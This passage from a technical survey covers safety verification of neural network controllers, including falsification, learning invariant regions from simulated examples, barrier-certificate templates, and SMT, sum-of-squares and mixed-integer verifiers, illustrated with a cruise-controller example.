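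A gradient would show directly which change in the starting state lowers the score. *D4+* explains that it is often unavailable because the score is not smooth. Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), in *NExG*, get similar guidance by learning the system's sensitivity from simulations. They train a separate network to estimate how the starting state must change to move the state at time t in a given direction. The search then works as follows:

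1. Simulate a trajectory, pick a target state in the unsafe set, and find the time t at which the trajectory comes closest to it.
2. Use the network to shift the starting state so that the state at time t moves a fraction s of the way to the target. Repeat this p times without simulating.
3. Simulate from the new start to correct the accumulated error, and go back to the second step.

If the estimates were exact, each round would multiply the remaining distance by 1 − sp. With s = 0.1 and p = 5, the distance would halve with every simulation and fall below 1% of its starting value after seven simulations. Goyal and colleagues prove a similar rate for estimates with small errors, but warn that the method can fail badly if the system is chaotic or the estimates are poor.

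An experiment compared NExG with S-TaLiRo, a widely used optimiser, over 250 runs per system. On four cruise controllers with six state variables, S-TaLiRo averaged 145 to 150 simulations of the 150 allowed, and its mean score stayed positive. NExG averaged 9 to 34 simulations, and its mean score was negative for three of the four controllers. These counts exclude the 440 trajectories used to train the sensitivity network, so NExG saves simulations overall only if the engineer reuses that network for several requirements. The "unsafe" sets were small boxes in the state space, and in one of them the two cars are more than 80 m apart. The experiment is therefore a better measure of how well each method steers towards a chosen state than of how well it finds crashes.

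I would start with random sampling, since it takes almost no work to set up, and move to an optimiser if it finds no violation. If the optimiser finds none either, that is weak evidence of safety. No tool in the 2026 competition found a violation in a steam condenser with a recurrent neural network, which might mean that the condenser is safe or that its violations are rare. Statistical estimates don't establish safety either. The tool Part-X estimates the share of inputs that violate a requirement. For a requirement on the gaps between five cars, its 95% interval for that share was zero to zero, even though it found a violation in nine of ten runs.

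### What a simulation yields

If the simulations show no real violation, the states they visited become examples for the learner. There are three kinds of example, and which kinds a run yields depends on where it started and how it ended. The original two-neuron network, with its weight of 0.1, gives one example of each kind.

**Positive examples** are states that the region must contain. Every state on a trajectory from the initial set is a positive example, because the region contains the starting state and the system can't leave it. For instance, a trip that begins at 60 m and 20 m/s reaches 42.5 m and 15 m/s after one second of full braking, so the region must contain the second state too.

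**Negative examples** are states that must be outside the invariant region. They include the unsafe states and every state from which a simulation reaches one. A car that starts at 30 m and 20 m/s is at 12.5 m and 15 m/s a second later and then crashes, so both states and every state the car passes through between them must be outside the region. This run starts outside the initial set, so its crash doesn't make the controller unsafe.

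**Implication examples** are pairs of states in which the second must be in the region if the first is. They come from single steps, including steps from states that are neither positive nor negative. For example, at 45 m and 20 m/s the car can still stop with 5 m to spare, but no trip from the initial set reaches this state because the network would have braked earlier. The region may therefore include this state or leave it out. If the region includes it, it must also include the state a tenth of a second later, about 43 m and 19.5 m/s.

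A run that starts outside the initial set and ends without a crash yields only implications. Its states can't be labeled negative, because they may be safe, or positive, because the system may never reach them. The whole chain of pairs is still worth storing. If a later simulation shows that the first state is reachable, all its successors become positive, and if the last state turns out to lead to a crash, all its predecessors become negative.

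With disturbances, one run under permitted disturbances is still enough to label a state positive or negative, since the region has to hold under all of them. A state can have several successors, one for each disturbance, and each gives its own implication. If exactly the same state is both positive and negative, the two runs join into a real violation, because the closed loop's future depends only on its present state. The stored state must therefore be complete, including the mode, the time since the last reading and any command still being held.

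### Why the learner needs implications

Implications are necessary because the verifier can't always express a failure as a label on one state. Suppose a candidate contains every known positive example and no known negative one, but the verifier finds a step that leads out of it. That step alone doesn't determine whether the first state should be outside the candidate or the second should be inside.

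If the learner accepts only positive and negative labels, the verifier has to guess whether to label the second state of a counterexample positive or the first negative, and either guess can rule out valid regions. In the earlier counterexample, a car at 11 m and 15 m/s moves to a gap of about 9.5 m. If the verifier labels the second state positive, every region the learner can then propose contains a state that leads to a crash. No invariant region fits that label, so the loop fails even though the controller is safe. For the pair that starts at 45 m and 20 m/s, labelling the first state negative would rule out the stopping region, which is a valid answer and may be the only one the learner's template can express.

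Garg and others solved this problem for computer programs in 2014 with a scheme called ICE, short for implication counterexamples. The verifier returns the pair itself and leaves the choice to the learner. In *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, Garg, Neider and colleagues describe this verifier as both honest, meaning that it never gives an example that rules out a valid invariant, and able to make progress, meaning that it can always refute a candidate that fails. A verifier that returns only labeled examples has to give up honesty to make progress. Their learners build decision trees from all three kinds of examples, and they found invariants for every program in a test suite of about 50.

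A program moves in discrete steps, so the states before and after each step can be recorded exactly as a pair. For a plant that changes continuously, a simulator has to compute the second state after a short interval, and rounding errors can make it slightly wrong. A wrong example can't produce a false proof, but it can make the learner miss a valid region.

### Where to sample

Most randomly chosen states give little information about where the region's boundary should go. For example, almost any candidate region would classify a car 150 m behind another and closing at 2 m/s as safe. Extra samples are worth taking in three places.

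The first is near the unsafe set. The region must contain the trajectories from the initial set that narrowly avoid a crash and exclude states from which the controller barely fails to avoid one, so both help locate its boundary. Falsification produces many such trajectories while searching for the lowest score, so it makes sense to save them all. Goyal and colleagues suggest stopping their search early to generate near misses.

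The second place to sample is just inside the boundary of the current candidate. At closing speeds up to 20 m/s, the gap shrinks by at most 2 m per step. If a candidate's boundary lies at a gap of 10 m, only states with gaps between 10 and 12 m can cross it in one step. In a domain of gaps from 0 to 200 m, that strip receives 1% of uniform samples, so sampling only inside it makes each simulation about 100 times as likely to test the boundary. The verifier will search the boundary too, but a simulation usually takes much less computation than a call to the verifier.

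The third is at mode switches. If a switch happens only on a line, such as a gap of exactly 30 m, uniform sampling almost never lands on it. The sampler should instead pick points on the line, apply the reset, and store the states before and after as an implication. In the wet-road example the switch can happen anywhere, so any state in the dry region gives a pair with the same gap and speed, first on a dry road and then on a wet one. Many of these pairs, such as the one at 50 m and 20 m/s, are counterexamples to a candidate that handles each mode correctly on its own.

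### How easily sampling misses a rare mode

If each independent sample has probability r of landing in a mode, the probability that N samples all miss it is (1 − r)^N. When r is 0.1%, 1,000 samples all miss the mode with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. Hitting it at least once with 95% probability takes ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) samples, or about 3,000.

One hit is also not much to learn from. Collecting at least ten, with the same probability of success, takes about 15,700 samples. If a system has ten such modes, hitting each at least once with that probability takes up to 5,300 samples.

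The formula assumes independent samples, but states from the same trajectory are not independent. Suppose each trip gives 1,000 states, and one trip in a thousand takes place entirely on a wet road. Wet states then make up 0.1% of the data, but 3,000 states may come from only three trips, which will almost certainly all be dry. The relevant sample size here is the number of trips, and 3,000 trips produce three million states.

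Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, tested this arithmetic on simulated systems, including a cart that can run into a wall. Moving the wall further away cut the share of random runs that touched it from 31.7% to 0.24%. By the formula, 8 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the wall in the first case, and about 1,250 are needed in the second. Language models then wrote simulators from the sampled runs. On the cart and a similar pendulum, whenever the sample missed the barrier, the simulator left it out and still passed its acceptance test. A planner that relied on such a simulator drove the system into the barrier, where it stayed.

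Missing a mode in the samples does less damage in the learning loop. If the verifier's model includes the mode, the gap only adds rounds, and it is easy to avoid. Implications are valid from any state, so the engineer can start a few hundred simulations in the rare mode. Positive examples need a real path from the initial set, but the falsifier can treat the mode change as one of its inputs and choose when the road turns wet.

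## Inferring a candidate region from the examples

The examples only partly determine the region. For a cruise controller closing at 15 m/s, the trips described so far put a gap of 42.5 m inside the region and a gap of 12.5 m outside it, so the boundary could lie anywhere in between. The rest depends on the template, the family of shapes from which the learner may choose. A small template gives the learner few unknowns to solve for and the verifier short formulas to check, but it may contain no invariant region. A rich template more often contains one, but the verifier may be unable to check it.

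### Polynomial level sets by linear programming

At any particular state, d and θ are known numbers, so a polynomial such as W = ad² + bdθ + cθ² is linear in its unknown coefficients a, b and c. Conditions on W at sampled states therefore become linear inequalities. A linear program, which optimises a linear quantity subject to such inequalities, can find suitable coefficients quickly even when there are thousands of them.

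Tuncali and colleagues built their learner this way for a car that follows a straight path at constant speed. The state is the car's distance d from the path and the angle θ between its heading and the path. At speed V, the distance changes at the rate V sin θ and the angle at the rate −u, where u is the turn rate the network outputs. The car starts within 1 unit of the path and within π/16 (about 11 degrees) of the path's direction. A state is unsafe if the distance exceeds 5 units or the angle exceeds a value just below 90 degrees.

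Their learner looks for a function W that is positive and falls along every trajectory outside the initial set. They call W a generator function, because any of its level sets W = ℓ could serve as the boundary of the region. The procedure has five steps:

1. Simulate the car from random starting states.
2. Require W to be positive at the sampled states and to fall along each trace.
3. Solve the linear program for the coefficients. If it has no solution, stop without a conclusion.
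4. Ask an SMT solver for a state, outside the initial set, where the rate of change of W is −0.000001 or more. If the solver finds one, simulate from that state, add the new constraints and go back to step 3.
5. Search for a level ℓ, by repeatedly halving a range of values, until the ellipse W ≤ ℓ contains the initial set and misses the unsafe set. The solver confirms both.

Step 4 leaves out the initial set because the solver would otherwise return the same point every time. The car settles at a point near the path, and W can't decrease there.

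For example, suppose the network is replaced by the rule u = 0.4d + θ and the speed is 1. One simulation starts at d = 2, θ = 0 and half a second later reaches d = 1.92, θ = −0.31. For W to fall between these two states, the coefficients must satisfy −0.31a − 0.60b + 0.10c < 0. A second simulation starts at d = 2, θ = 0.4, with the car still heading away from the path, and reaches d = 2.07, θ = −0.08. This adds the constraint 0.28a − 0.97b − 0.15c < 0. A circle, with a = c = 1 and b = 0, satisfies the first inequality but violates the second. The values a = 1, b = 1, c = 1.25 satisfy both, and the resulting W falls at every state that lies outside the initial set and has an angle of up to 90 degrees.

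The level ℓ still has to be chosen. On the initial set, W is largest at a corner, where it is about 1.24, so the ellipse W ≤ ℓ contains the whole set when ℓ is at least 1.25. The ellipse extends to an angle of √ℓ and a distance of √(1.25ℓ), so it avoids the unsafe set for ℓ up to about 2.4. Any level between 1.25 and 2.4 gives an invariant region.

The real networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 neurons with smooth activations. Tuncali and colleagues trained them by evolutionary search on a path with several bends, although the proofs cover only a straight path. They repeated each verification 30 times with different random simulations. The table gives averages for seven of the twelve network sizes.

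| Neurons | Rounds to find W | Linear program, s per round | Solver query, s per round | Total time, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 55 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 49 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 35 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 379.8 | 746 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 379.4 | 643 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 19.1 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 50.4 | 153 |

Learning took little time at every network size, and the first candidate often passed. This is not too surprising, since a quadratic in two variables has only three coefficients to learn. Solver queries took most of the total time only at 300 and 500 neurons, and the time per query did not rise steadily with network size. The 300-neuron network took almost five times as long as the 1,000-neuron one, which Tuncali and colleagues attribute to the solver's heuristics.

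Adding variables would not make the linear program much harder to solve, since a polynomial of degree four in six variables has only 210 coefficients. A second mode doubles the number of unknowns, and each sampled jump adds an inequality that links the two functions. This inequality stays linear if the factor γ is fixed in advance. A quadratic W is about as easy to verify as any candidate, because its gradient is linear and its level sets are ellipses. But the query still includes the whole network, because the rate of change of W depends on the command.

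The weakness of this learner is that W has to decrease everywhere outside the initial set, not just on the boundary of the region. No W meets this condition for the cruise controller. A car that has matched speeds at a gap of 30 m is outside the initial set and stays there, so W stays constant. The method suits systems that settle towards one place, such as a path follower.

### Polyhedra and decision trees

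A decision tree describes a region by a sequence of tests, such as whether the gap is at least 36 m. Each leaf marks the states that reach it as inside or outside the region. To build the tree, the learner picks the test that best separates positive from negative examples, splits the examples by its result, and repeats this on each part until no part contains both kinds.

Suppose the cruise controller has three positive examples, with gaps of 60, 42.5 and 30 m at closing speeds of 20, 15 and 10 m/s, and two negative ones, 30 m at 20 m/s and 12.5 m at 15 m/s. Two tests separate the positive examples from the negative ones. A state is inside the region if the gap is at least 36 m; otherwise, it is inside only if the closing speed is at most 12.5 m/s. This candidate is poor because it includes a car 1 m behind another and closing at 12 m/s. The verifier would reject it, and each new example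 would add another step to the region's staircase-shaped boundary.

No staircase can work here if the car moves continuously. Wherever the boundary is a fixed gap, such as 36 m, a car that is closing in simply drives across it. The learner needs tests that combine the two variables. The single test "gap at least 2v", where v is the closing speed, separates all five examples. It fails at high speed, because at 40 m and 20 m/s the brakes reduce 2v by only 10 m/s while the gap shrinks at 20 m/s. A second slanted edge repairs this, and the region becomes a polyhedron with four conditions:

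- the gap is at least 0
- the gap is at least 2v
- the gap is at least 4v − 20
- v is at most 20

This region is invariant for the two-neuron network when its commands are updated continuously. A car on an edge of the form "gap = mv − k" stays inside the region if m times its braking is at least v. On the first slanted edge, m = 2 and v runs from 0 to 10. Substituting gap = 2v into the network's formulas gives braking of at least v/2, so the condition holds. On the second, m = 4 and v runs from 10 to 20. The network brakes fully there, at 5 m/s², so m times the braking is 20, which is at least v. The region also contains the whole initial set, whose tightest corner, 60 m at 20 m/s, lies on the second edge.

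To construct slanted tests, the learner can try all slopes up to some limit or derive them from the data. In the second approach, it merges positive examples into larger and larger polyhedra, avoiding any merge whose result would contain a negative example. Every edge of the final polyhedra becomes a test that the tree may use.

Implication examples affect how the tree grows. Suppose the learner is about to mark a leaf as inside, and the leaf contains the unlabeled state 45 m at 20 m/s. The state's successor, 43 m at 19.5 m/s, must then also be inside, so the learner labels the successor positive before building the remaining branches. The tree learner of Garg and colleagues also gives lower scores to tests that separate the two states of a pair.

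The polyhedra formed by merging the positive examples already separate the examples, but their edges are still passed to a tree because a region that fits the sample tightly hardly ever generalises. Under full braking from 60 m and 20 m/s, the gap follows the curve 20 + v²/10. The smallest polyhedron around the visited states has a straight edge from 60 m at 20 m/s to 42.5 m at 15 m/s. At 17.5 m/s, the edge is at 51.25 m but the car is at 50.6 m, outside the region. Adding this state to the sample replaces the edge with two shorter ones, whose largest error is a quarter as big, but the car leaves through those too, and the loop can repeat this forever.

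The tight region has the opposite fault at large gaps. If no simulation started more than 100 m away, the polyhedron ends at 100 m, and the verifier returns an initial state at 101 m as a counterexample. A decision tree would have no boundary there, because there are no negative examples beyond 100 m to separate from the positive ones. The successful region above also extends somewhat beyond the sampled states. At 15 m/s, its edge is at 40 m, between the visited state at 42.5 m and the stopping distance of 22.5 m.

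Growing a tree is fast, but computing general polyhedra can take time exponential in the number of variables. A common compromise is the octagon, which allows only bounds on single variables and on sums and differences of two. An octagon in ten variables has at most 200 bounds. Its fixed slopes are restrictive, though, because the cruise region needs slopes of 2 and 4, and rescaling the speed can turn only one of them into 1.

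Straight edges help the verifier most when the network uses ReLU neurons and the plant is linear, because the query then splits into linear pieces that an exact solver can handle. A tree with many leaves is harder to check, especially under continuous flow. Its region is a union of polyhedra, and the verifier must distinguish the parts of their edges that form the outer boundary from those that only separate adjacent polyhedra.

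### Neural networks trained on broken conditions

A neural network can also represent the barrier certificate B itself. This network is separate from the controller, and the learner trains it with a loss, a number that measures how badly B breaks the required conditions on the examples. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* defines the loss as a weighted sum of three terms:

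- Start: max(0, B(x) + ε₁), summed over sampled initial states.
- Safety: max(0, −B(x) + ε₂), summed over sampled unsafe states.
- Flow: max(0, ∇B(x)·f(x) + ε₃), summed over sampled states where B lies between −ε₄ and ε₄.

An initial state with B = −2 adds nothing to the total if ε₁ is small, while one with B = 0.3 adds 0.3 + ε₁. Training adjusts the weights of B to lower the total and stops when every term is zero.

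The constants ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are safety margins by which the conditions should hold at the sampled states, so that nearby unsampled states are likely to satisfy them too. The constant ε₄ sets the width of a narrow belt around the boundary B = 0. The flow condition matters only on that boundary, but a sample almost never lands exactly there, so the loss uses the belt.

A belt that is too narrow may contain few samples. In a path-following example similar to the one above, the samples formed a 256 by 256 grid of states, spaced 0.047 apart in distance, and ε₄ was 0.01. Where B rises by 1 per unit of distance, the belt is 0.02 wide, so more than half of the grid's rows can cross it without having a sample inside it.

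This loss needs no simulations, because the formula for f gives the direction of motion at any state. For a system that moves in steps, the loss can include implication examples through a term such as max(0, min(−B(x), B(x′))), where x′ is the successor of state x. The term is positive only when x is strictly inside the region and x′ is outside.

A training loss of zero does not guarantee that the certificate is valid between the sampled states. In the path-following example, the first certificate reached zero loss with all three margins set to zero but failed formal verification. Raising ε₃ to 0.01 and training further gave a certificate that passed. Small margins make training faster, but large ones make verification easier, so the recommended practice is to start with small margins and raise them after each failed check.

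A larger margin on the rate at which B falls doesn't always help. Suppose the state moves at a speed of 100, the gradient of B has length 1, and the angle between the velocity and the gradient is 90.6 degrees. B then falls at a rate of about 1, but the verifier works with approximate bounds on the gradient, and an error of one degree is enough to make the bound on the rate positive. A fourth term fixes this by requiring the cosine of the angle, which is the rate divided by the lengths of both vectors, to be below −ε₅.

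The method needs the certificate's gradient, so it replaces ReLU with a smoothed version in B's hidden layer of ten neurons. Even with such a small network, verification took much longer with three state variables than with two. Three examples with two variables took 5 to 15 s, while a bicycle example and an academic example, each with three variables, took 1,345 s and 6,071 s. Average training times ranged from 26 to 891 s.

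In these examples, training changed the controller's weights together with those of B, so the controller could adapt to the certificate. To prove a property of a finished controller, which can't adapt, the engineer freezes its weights and trains only B.

### Networks that expand to polynomials

The certificate network can be much easier to verify if its output is a polynomial. Zhao and colleagues get a polynomial by replacing the usual nonlinear functions with products of linear ones. Each hidden neuron computes two linear functions of the state and outputs their product, so a layer of these neurons gives a polynomial of degree two, and further multiplications raise the degree. The stopping region needs only two neurons. One multiplies v by 0.1v, the other multiplies d by −1, and their sum is v²/10 − d.

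The learner trains one network for each mode of a hybrid system. Its loss has a term for each of the four conditions on start, flow, jump and safety, and a fifth that keeps the jump factor γ from going negative. With the signs used here, the two terms that differ from the ordinary neural loss are:

- Flow in mode m: max(0, ∇Bₘ(x)·fₘ(x) − λₘ(x)Bₘ(x)), summed over samples from the whole domain of the mode.
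- Jump from mode m to mode n: max(0, Bₙ(R(x)) − γ(x)Bₘ(x)), summed over samples where the guard permits the jump.

Because of the polynomial λ, the flow term applies to every sample and needs no belt around the boundary.

Once training has fixed the certificates, a program can check each condition by writing a polynomial as a sum of squares, which proves that the polynomial is never negative. This problem is convex because the certificates are already known. Searching for them and the factors λ and γ at the same time would be a nonconvex problem, because the unknowns multiply each other.

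An experiment on eight systems compared this design with two others. The product networks, which multiply two different linear functions, succeeded on all eight. Networks that square a single linear function succeeded on five. ReLU certificates with an SMT solver succeeded on four, and were faster than the product networks on all four. On one system with six variables, they took 0.2 s, compared with 13 s for the product networks. They failed on the other four systems, including the three with the most complicated combination of size and dynamics, where the solver exceeded its one-hour limit.

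The full benchmark set had 36 systems, each with a one-hour limit. The method solved 34, while the best of the four alternatives solved 17.

| Systems | State variables | Solved | Rounds | Time, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hybrid | 2 to 3 | 10 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 44 |
| 20 continuous | 2 to 12 | 18 | 1 to 12 | 0.4 to 2,169 |
| 6 continuous | 13 to 23 | 6 | 2 to 5 | 37 to 1,995 |

The system with 23 variables needed three rounds, and verification took 1,980 of its 1,995 s. Verification therefore takes most of the time for the largest systems, but with an SMT solver this happens at a much lower dimension. The number of variables does not predict difficulty very well, though. The two failures had only three and four variables, and at least one older tool solved each of them within two seconds.

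The hybrid results are encouraging, but none of those systems has more than three variables. The method also requires polynomial dynamics, so an engineer would first have to approximate a ReLU or sigmoid controller by a polynomial, bound the error over the whole domain, and treat that error as a disturbance.

### Penalising whole sets instead of points

The losses so far evaluate the conditions at single states, so they can miss a violation between two samples. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, replace the samples with sets that cover all the relevant states. They use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole set of inputs, and penalise the worst value that the bounds allow:

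- Safety: max(0, ε − the lower bound on B over the unsafe set).
- Start: max(0, the upper bound on B over the initial set).
- Flow: max(0, the upper bound on the rate of B + ε), summed over small pieces that together cover the boundary.

Covering the boundary takes the most work because the boundary moves whenever training changes the weights. In each iteration, the program splits the state space into pieces, discards every piece where the bounds show that B can't be zero, and splits the rest again. It then bounds the gradient of B and the velocity f over each remaining piece, and multiplies these bounds to bound the rate at which B changes.

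If this loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold at every state, so the certificate is proven without a separate verifier. But a positive loss is ambiguous, since B may violate a condition or the bounds may just be too loose. Nor does it identify a concrete state at which a condition fails, as an ordinary counterexample would.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested the method on 13 continuous systems with two to nine variables, using ten random initialisations for each. Every run produced a proof, and the average time per system ranged from 0.5 to 19 s. They compared it with FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training a network and checking it:

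| System | Variables | Set-based, s | Set-based success | FOSSIL, s | FOSSIL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo, linear | 6 | 3.1 | 100% | 12.2 | 70% |
| Peruffo, linear | 8 | 1.0 | 100% | 47.7 | 80% |
| Lyapunov, polynomial | 3 | 2.1 | 100% | 0.5 | 100% |
| Exponential, nonpolynomial | 2 | 19.0 | 100% | 0.1 | 100% |
| Ratschan, nonpolynomial | 9 | 1.1 | 100% | 1.6 | 100% |

The set-based method was faster on nine of the 13 systems, by the largest margin on the one with eight variables. FOSSIL was faster on the other four, which all have two or three variables, and was nearly 200 times faster on the exponential system. The set-based method therefore seems to improve reliability and performance in higher dimensions more than it improves speed in general.

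The perfect success rate also depends on choosing good settings for each system. For the Lyapunov system, a network with one hidden layer never succeeded with the coarsest splitting of the boundary and always succeeded with a finer one. For the exponential system, a purely linear network failed with every setting, and the best combination in that experiment succeeded in 90% of runs. Kranzlmüller and colleagues prove that the computation needed for one iteration grows only linearly with the number of pieces. But the number of pieces needed for tight bounds may grow quickly with the dimension, and the proof doesn't limit that number.

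The published method covers continuous flow in a single mode. A hybrid version would need one certificate for each mode and a further term that bounds the jump condition over each guard set. This looks feasible with the same tools.

### Choosing a template

A sensible approach is to start with the smallest template that could plausibly fit and enlarge it when the learner or the verifier fails. This is quick with a linear program, because the solver detects immediately when no coefficients fit the constraints. With a neural template, a loss that stops falling could just mean a poor initialisation or too little training. The simulated trajectories can suggest an initial shape. If they all spiral towards one point, an ellipse may be enough, but a safe set with a hole, or several separate unsafe sets, requires a more flexible template.

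The dimensions in the table come from the experiments described above and are not hard limits. For polyhedra, the table instead gives a rough guide based on how the computation they require grows.

| State variables | Shape of the safe set | Available verifier | Template to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Oval around a resting point | SMT solver that handles the network's activations | Quadratic level set by linear programming |
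| 2 to 4, or up to about 10 with octagons | Straight edges and corners, perhaps in separate pieces | Exact solver for linear formulas, with a ReLU controller and a linear plant | Polyhedron or decision tree |
| 2 or 3 | Curved or irregular | SMT solver for nonlinear formulas | Neural network with about ten smooth neurons |
| 2 or 3 with several modes, up to about 20 with one | Smooth, possibly different in each mode | Sum-of-squares program, with polynomial dynamics | Polynomial network for each mode |
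| Up to 9, one mode | Irregular, or with several initial or unsafe sets | Bound propagation | Neural network with set-based training |

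## Checking the candidate over all states

The verifier must either find a state that breaks a condition or prove that none exists. It can't test infinitely many states one at a time, so it uses methods that rule out whole sets of states at once.

Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, write the search for continuous flow as one formula. A state x is a counterexample if any of these holds:

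- x is an initial state and B(x) > 0
- x is an unsafe state and B(x) ≤ 0
- B(x) = 0 and B is rising at x

The third line tests the weaker flow condition, so a complete check must also confirm that the gradient of B is nonzero on the boundary.

For the stopping region, checking the third line means looking for a closing speed v between 0 and 20 m/s at which the two-neuron network, given a gap of v²/10, commands less than 5. The earlier calculation showed that no such speed exists.

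### SMT solvers

An SMT solver accepts such a question almost as written, including the controller's formulas. It treats each ReLU neuron as having two cases, on or off. The solver picks a case for each neuron and tests whether the remaining arithmetic constraints have a solution. If they have none, it works out which choices conflict, rules out that combination and tries another. The cruise controller's two neurons and its brake limit give eight combinations. A network with 100 neurons gives about 10³⁰. The solver skips most of them, but its running time can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

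The solver Z3 is exact for polynomial formulas. If it returns "no solution", the condition holds, and any solution it returns is a real counterexample. But exact methods for polynomials take time doubly exponential in the number of variables in the worst case, and Z3 cannot handle sines, exponentials or tanh neurons.

The solver dReal accepts all of these. It covers the states with boxes, uses interval arithmetic to discard boxes that cannot contain a solution, and splits the rest until they are tiny. If dReal reports no solution, none exists, so its proofs are as good as Z3's. If it reports a solution, that solution is guaranteed only after a perturbation of size delta, which Peruffo and colleagues set to a millionth. The result can therefore be a false alarm when a condition holds by a very small margin. Either solver can also run out of time, leaving the candidate neither proved nor refuted.

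Peruffo and colleagues tested a loop with these solvers on eight systems, using a laptop and a 60 s time limit for the verifier. The certificates were small neural networks, mostly with polynomial neurons to keep the solver's formula short. None of the systems had a neural network controller.

| System | State variables | Solver | Rounds | Total verification time, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux, polynomial | 2 | dReal | 1 | 0.04 |
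| Exponential and sine terms | 2 | dReal | 2 | 0.01 |
| Aircraft avoiding an obstacle | 3 | dReal | 1 | 0.01 |
| Polynomial, nonconvex sets | 2 | dReal | 2 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid with two modes | 2 | Z3 | 8 | 15.5 |
| Linear | 4 | Z3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Linear | 6 | Z3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Linear | 8 | Z3 | 2 | 74.6 |

The last three rows show how quickly solving time can grow with dimension. Over 100 repeated runs, one call to Z3 averaged 0.67 s with six variables and 32 s with eight, and the slowest took 52 s. These were easy problems, with linear dynamics and a plane as the candidate's boundary. A curved candidate or a neural controller would make the formula harder to solve.

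The flow condition takes most of the time to check, because its formula is the most complicated and applies only on the thin boundary B = 0. Peruffo and colleagues therefore check the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets first, and skip the flow check if either fails. If the flow check times out, they search for a failing state in a belt around the boundary, where B lies between −0.05 and 0.05. This search is usually easier, and if no state in the belt fails, none on the boundary does. A failing state in the belt may lie off the boundary, though, so it does not refute the candidate.

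A solver normally returns one counterexample. Getting another means adding a condition that excludes the first state and solving again, which is slow and may produce a state right next to the first. Peruffo and colleagues instead scatter random points around the first counterexample, then move each point along the gradient of B, or of B's rate of change, in the direction that makes the violation worse. The gradients are quick to compute, and the learner gets a batch of informative states from one solver call.

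### Sums of squares for polynomials

If the plant, the controller and B are all polynomials, a verifier can prove a condition by rewriting it as a sum of terms that are visibly never negative. The start condition for the stopping region requires d − v²/10 ≥ 0 for all gaps of at least 60 m and closing speeds of up to 20 m/s. The proof is one line:

d − v²/10 = (d − 60) + 0.1(400 − v²) + 20

On the initial set, neither bracket is negative, so the left side is at least 20. In general, sum-of-squares polynomials replace the constants 1, 0.1 and 20. A solver finds these polynomials by convex optimization, since each one corresponds to a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and matching the coefficients on both sides gives linear equations.

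The matrix grows much more slowly with dimension than the number of boxes in a grid does. For a sum of squares of degree four, the matrix has 28 rows with six state variables and 300 with 23. Degree matters more, and at degree six, 23 variables need 2,600 rows.

If the solver succeeds, it returns an identity that anyone can check by multiplying it out. A failure doesn't show that the condition is false, because the condition may be true but need polynomials of higher degree. The solver doesn't return a failing state in either case, so the loop then needs a separate search for a counterexample.

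The "yes" also needs checking, because the optimization uses rounded numbers and the identity may hold only approximately. Peruffo and colleagues used SOSTOOLS, a standard sum-of-squares program, to construct certificates for the same eight systems. It produced five, each in under half a minute, which they then checked with Z3. Z3 verified one, refuted one and timed out on three. Peruffo and colleagues attribute the timeouts to coefficients with many digits and very different sizes. The test is small, but it suggests that an exact solver may fail to confirm a numerical certificate even when the certificate is correct.

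### Integer variables and linear pieces for ReLU networks

For a ReLU network, a verifier can instead exploit the network's linear pieces. Mixed-integer programming encodes the choice of piece with variables that must be 0 or 1. Take the cruise controller's first neuron, h = max(0, z) with z = v − 0.1d. For gaps up to 200 m and closing speeds from 0 to 20 m/s, z lies between −20 and 20. The program replaces the neuron by four inequalities and a variable a that is 0 or 1:

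- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ z + 20(1 − a)
- h ≤ 20a

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. To maximise the violation of a condition, the solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose optimum is an upper bound on the true violation. If that bound is zero or less, the condition holds. Otherwise the solver fixes one of the variables at 0 and then at 1, and bounds the violation in each case.

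This method can check the polyhedron from the previous section when the controller issues a command every tenth of a second, because the polyhedron's edges and the car's motion over one step are both linear. For the edge "gap at least 2v", the solver maximises 2v′ − d′, where v′ and d′ are the closing speed and gap one step later. The maximum is −0.025, at a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s. For the edge "gap at least 4v − 20", the corresponding maximum is also −0.025, at 60 m and 20 m/s. A closing car therefore never crosses either edge in one step, though it may come within 2.5 cm of doing so.

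If the maximum is positive, the state that attains it is a counterexample. Whether or not the maximum is positive, the answer is exact up to the solver's numerical tolerance. However, curved dynamics or a curved boundary must first be converted to piecewise linear form, and each neuron that can switch may double the number of cases.

An alternative is to list the linear pieces and check them one by one. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, do this for a certificate that is itself a ReLU network:

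1. Divide the state space into small cubes, compute bounds on B over each cube, and keep only the cubes where B could be zero.
2. In each remaining cube, bound the neurons to find those that could switch, list the possible combinations, and use linear programs to discard the ones that never occur on the boundary.
3. On each linear piece of the boundary, solve a nonlinear program that looks for a failing state.
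4. Do the same where pieces meet, because B has no gradient at those points.

Checking the sides of a region but not its corners can produce a false proof. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the region is a diamond with corners one unit from the origin. The variable x₁ changes at the rate x₁ + u, where u is the control, and x₂ changes at the rate −x₁ + 5x₂. At every point on the sides between the corners, some choice of u keeps the state inside. At the top corner, however, the state leaves the region whatever the choice of u, because x₂ rises at a rate of 5 and u affects only the rate of x₁.

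The table gives results for some of their certificates.

| State variables | Certificate network | Linear pieces | Exact check, s | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 layer of 20 | 13 | 0.4 | 0.4 s |
| 2 | 1 layer of 64 | 47 | 2.0 | over 3 hours |
| 2 | 1 layer of 1,024 | 548 | 108 | over 3 hours |
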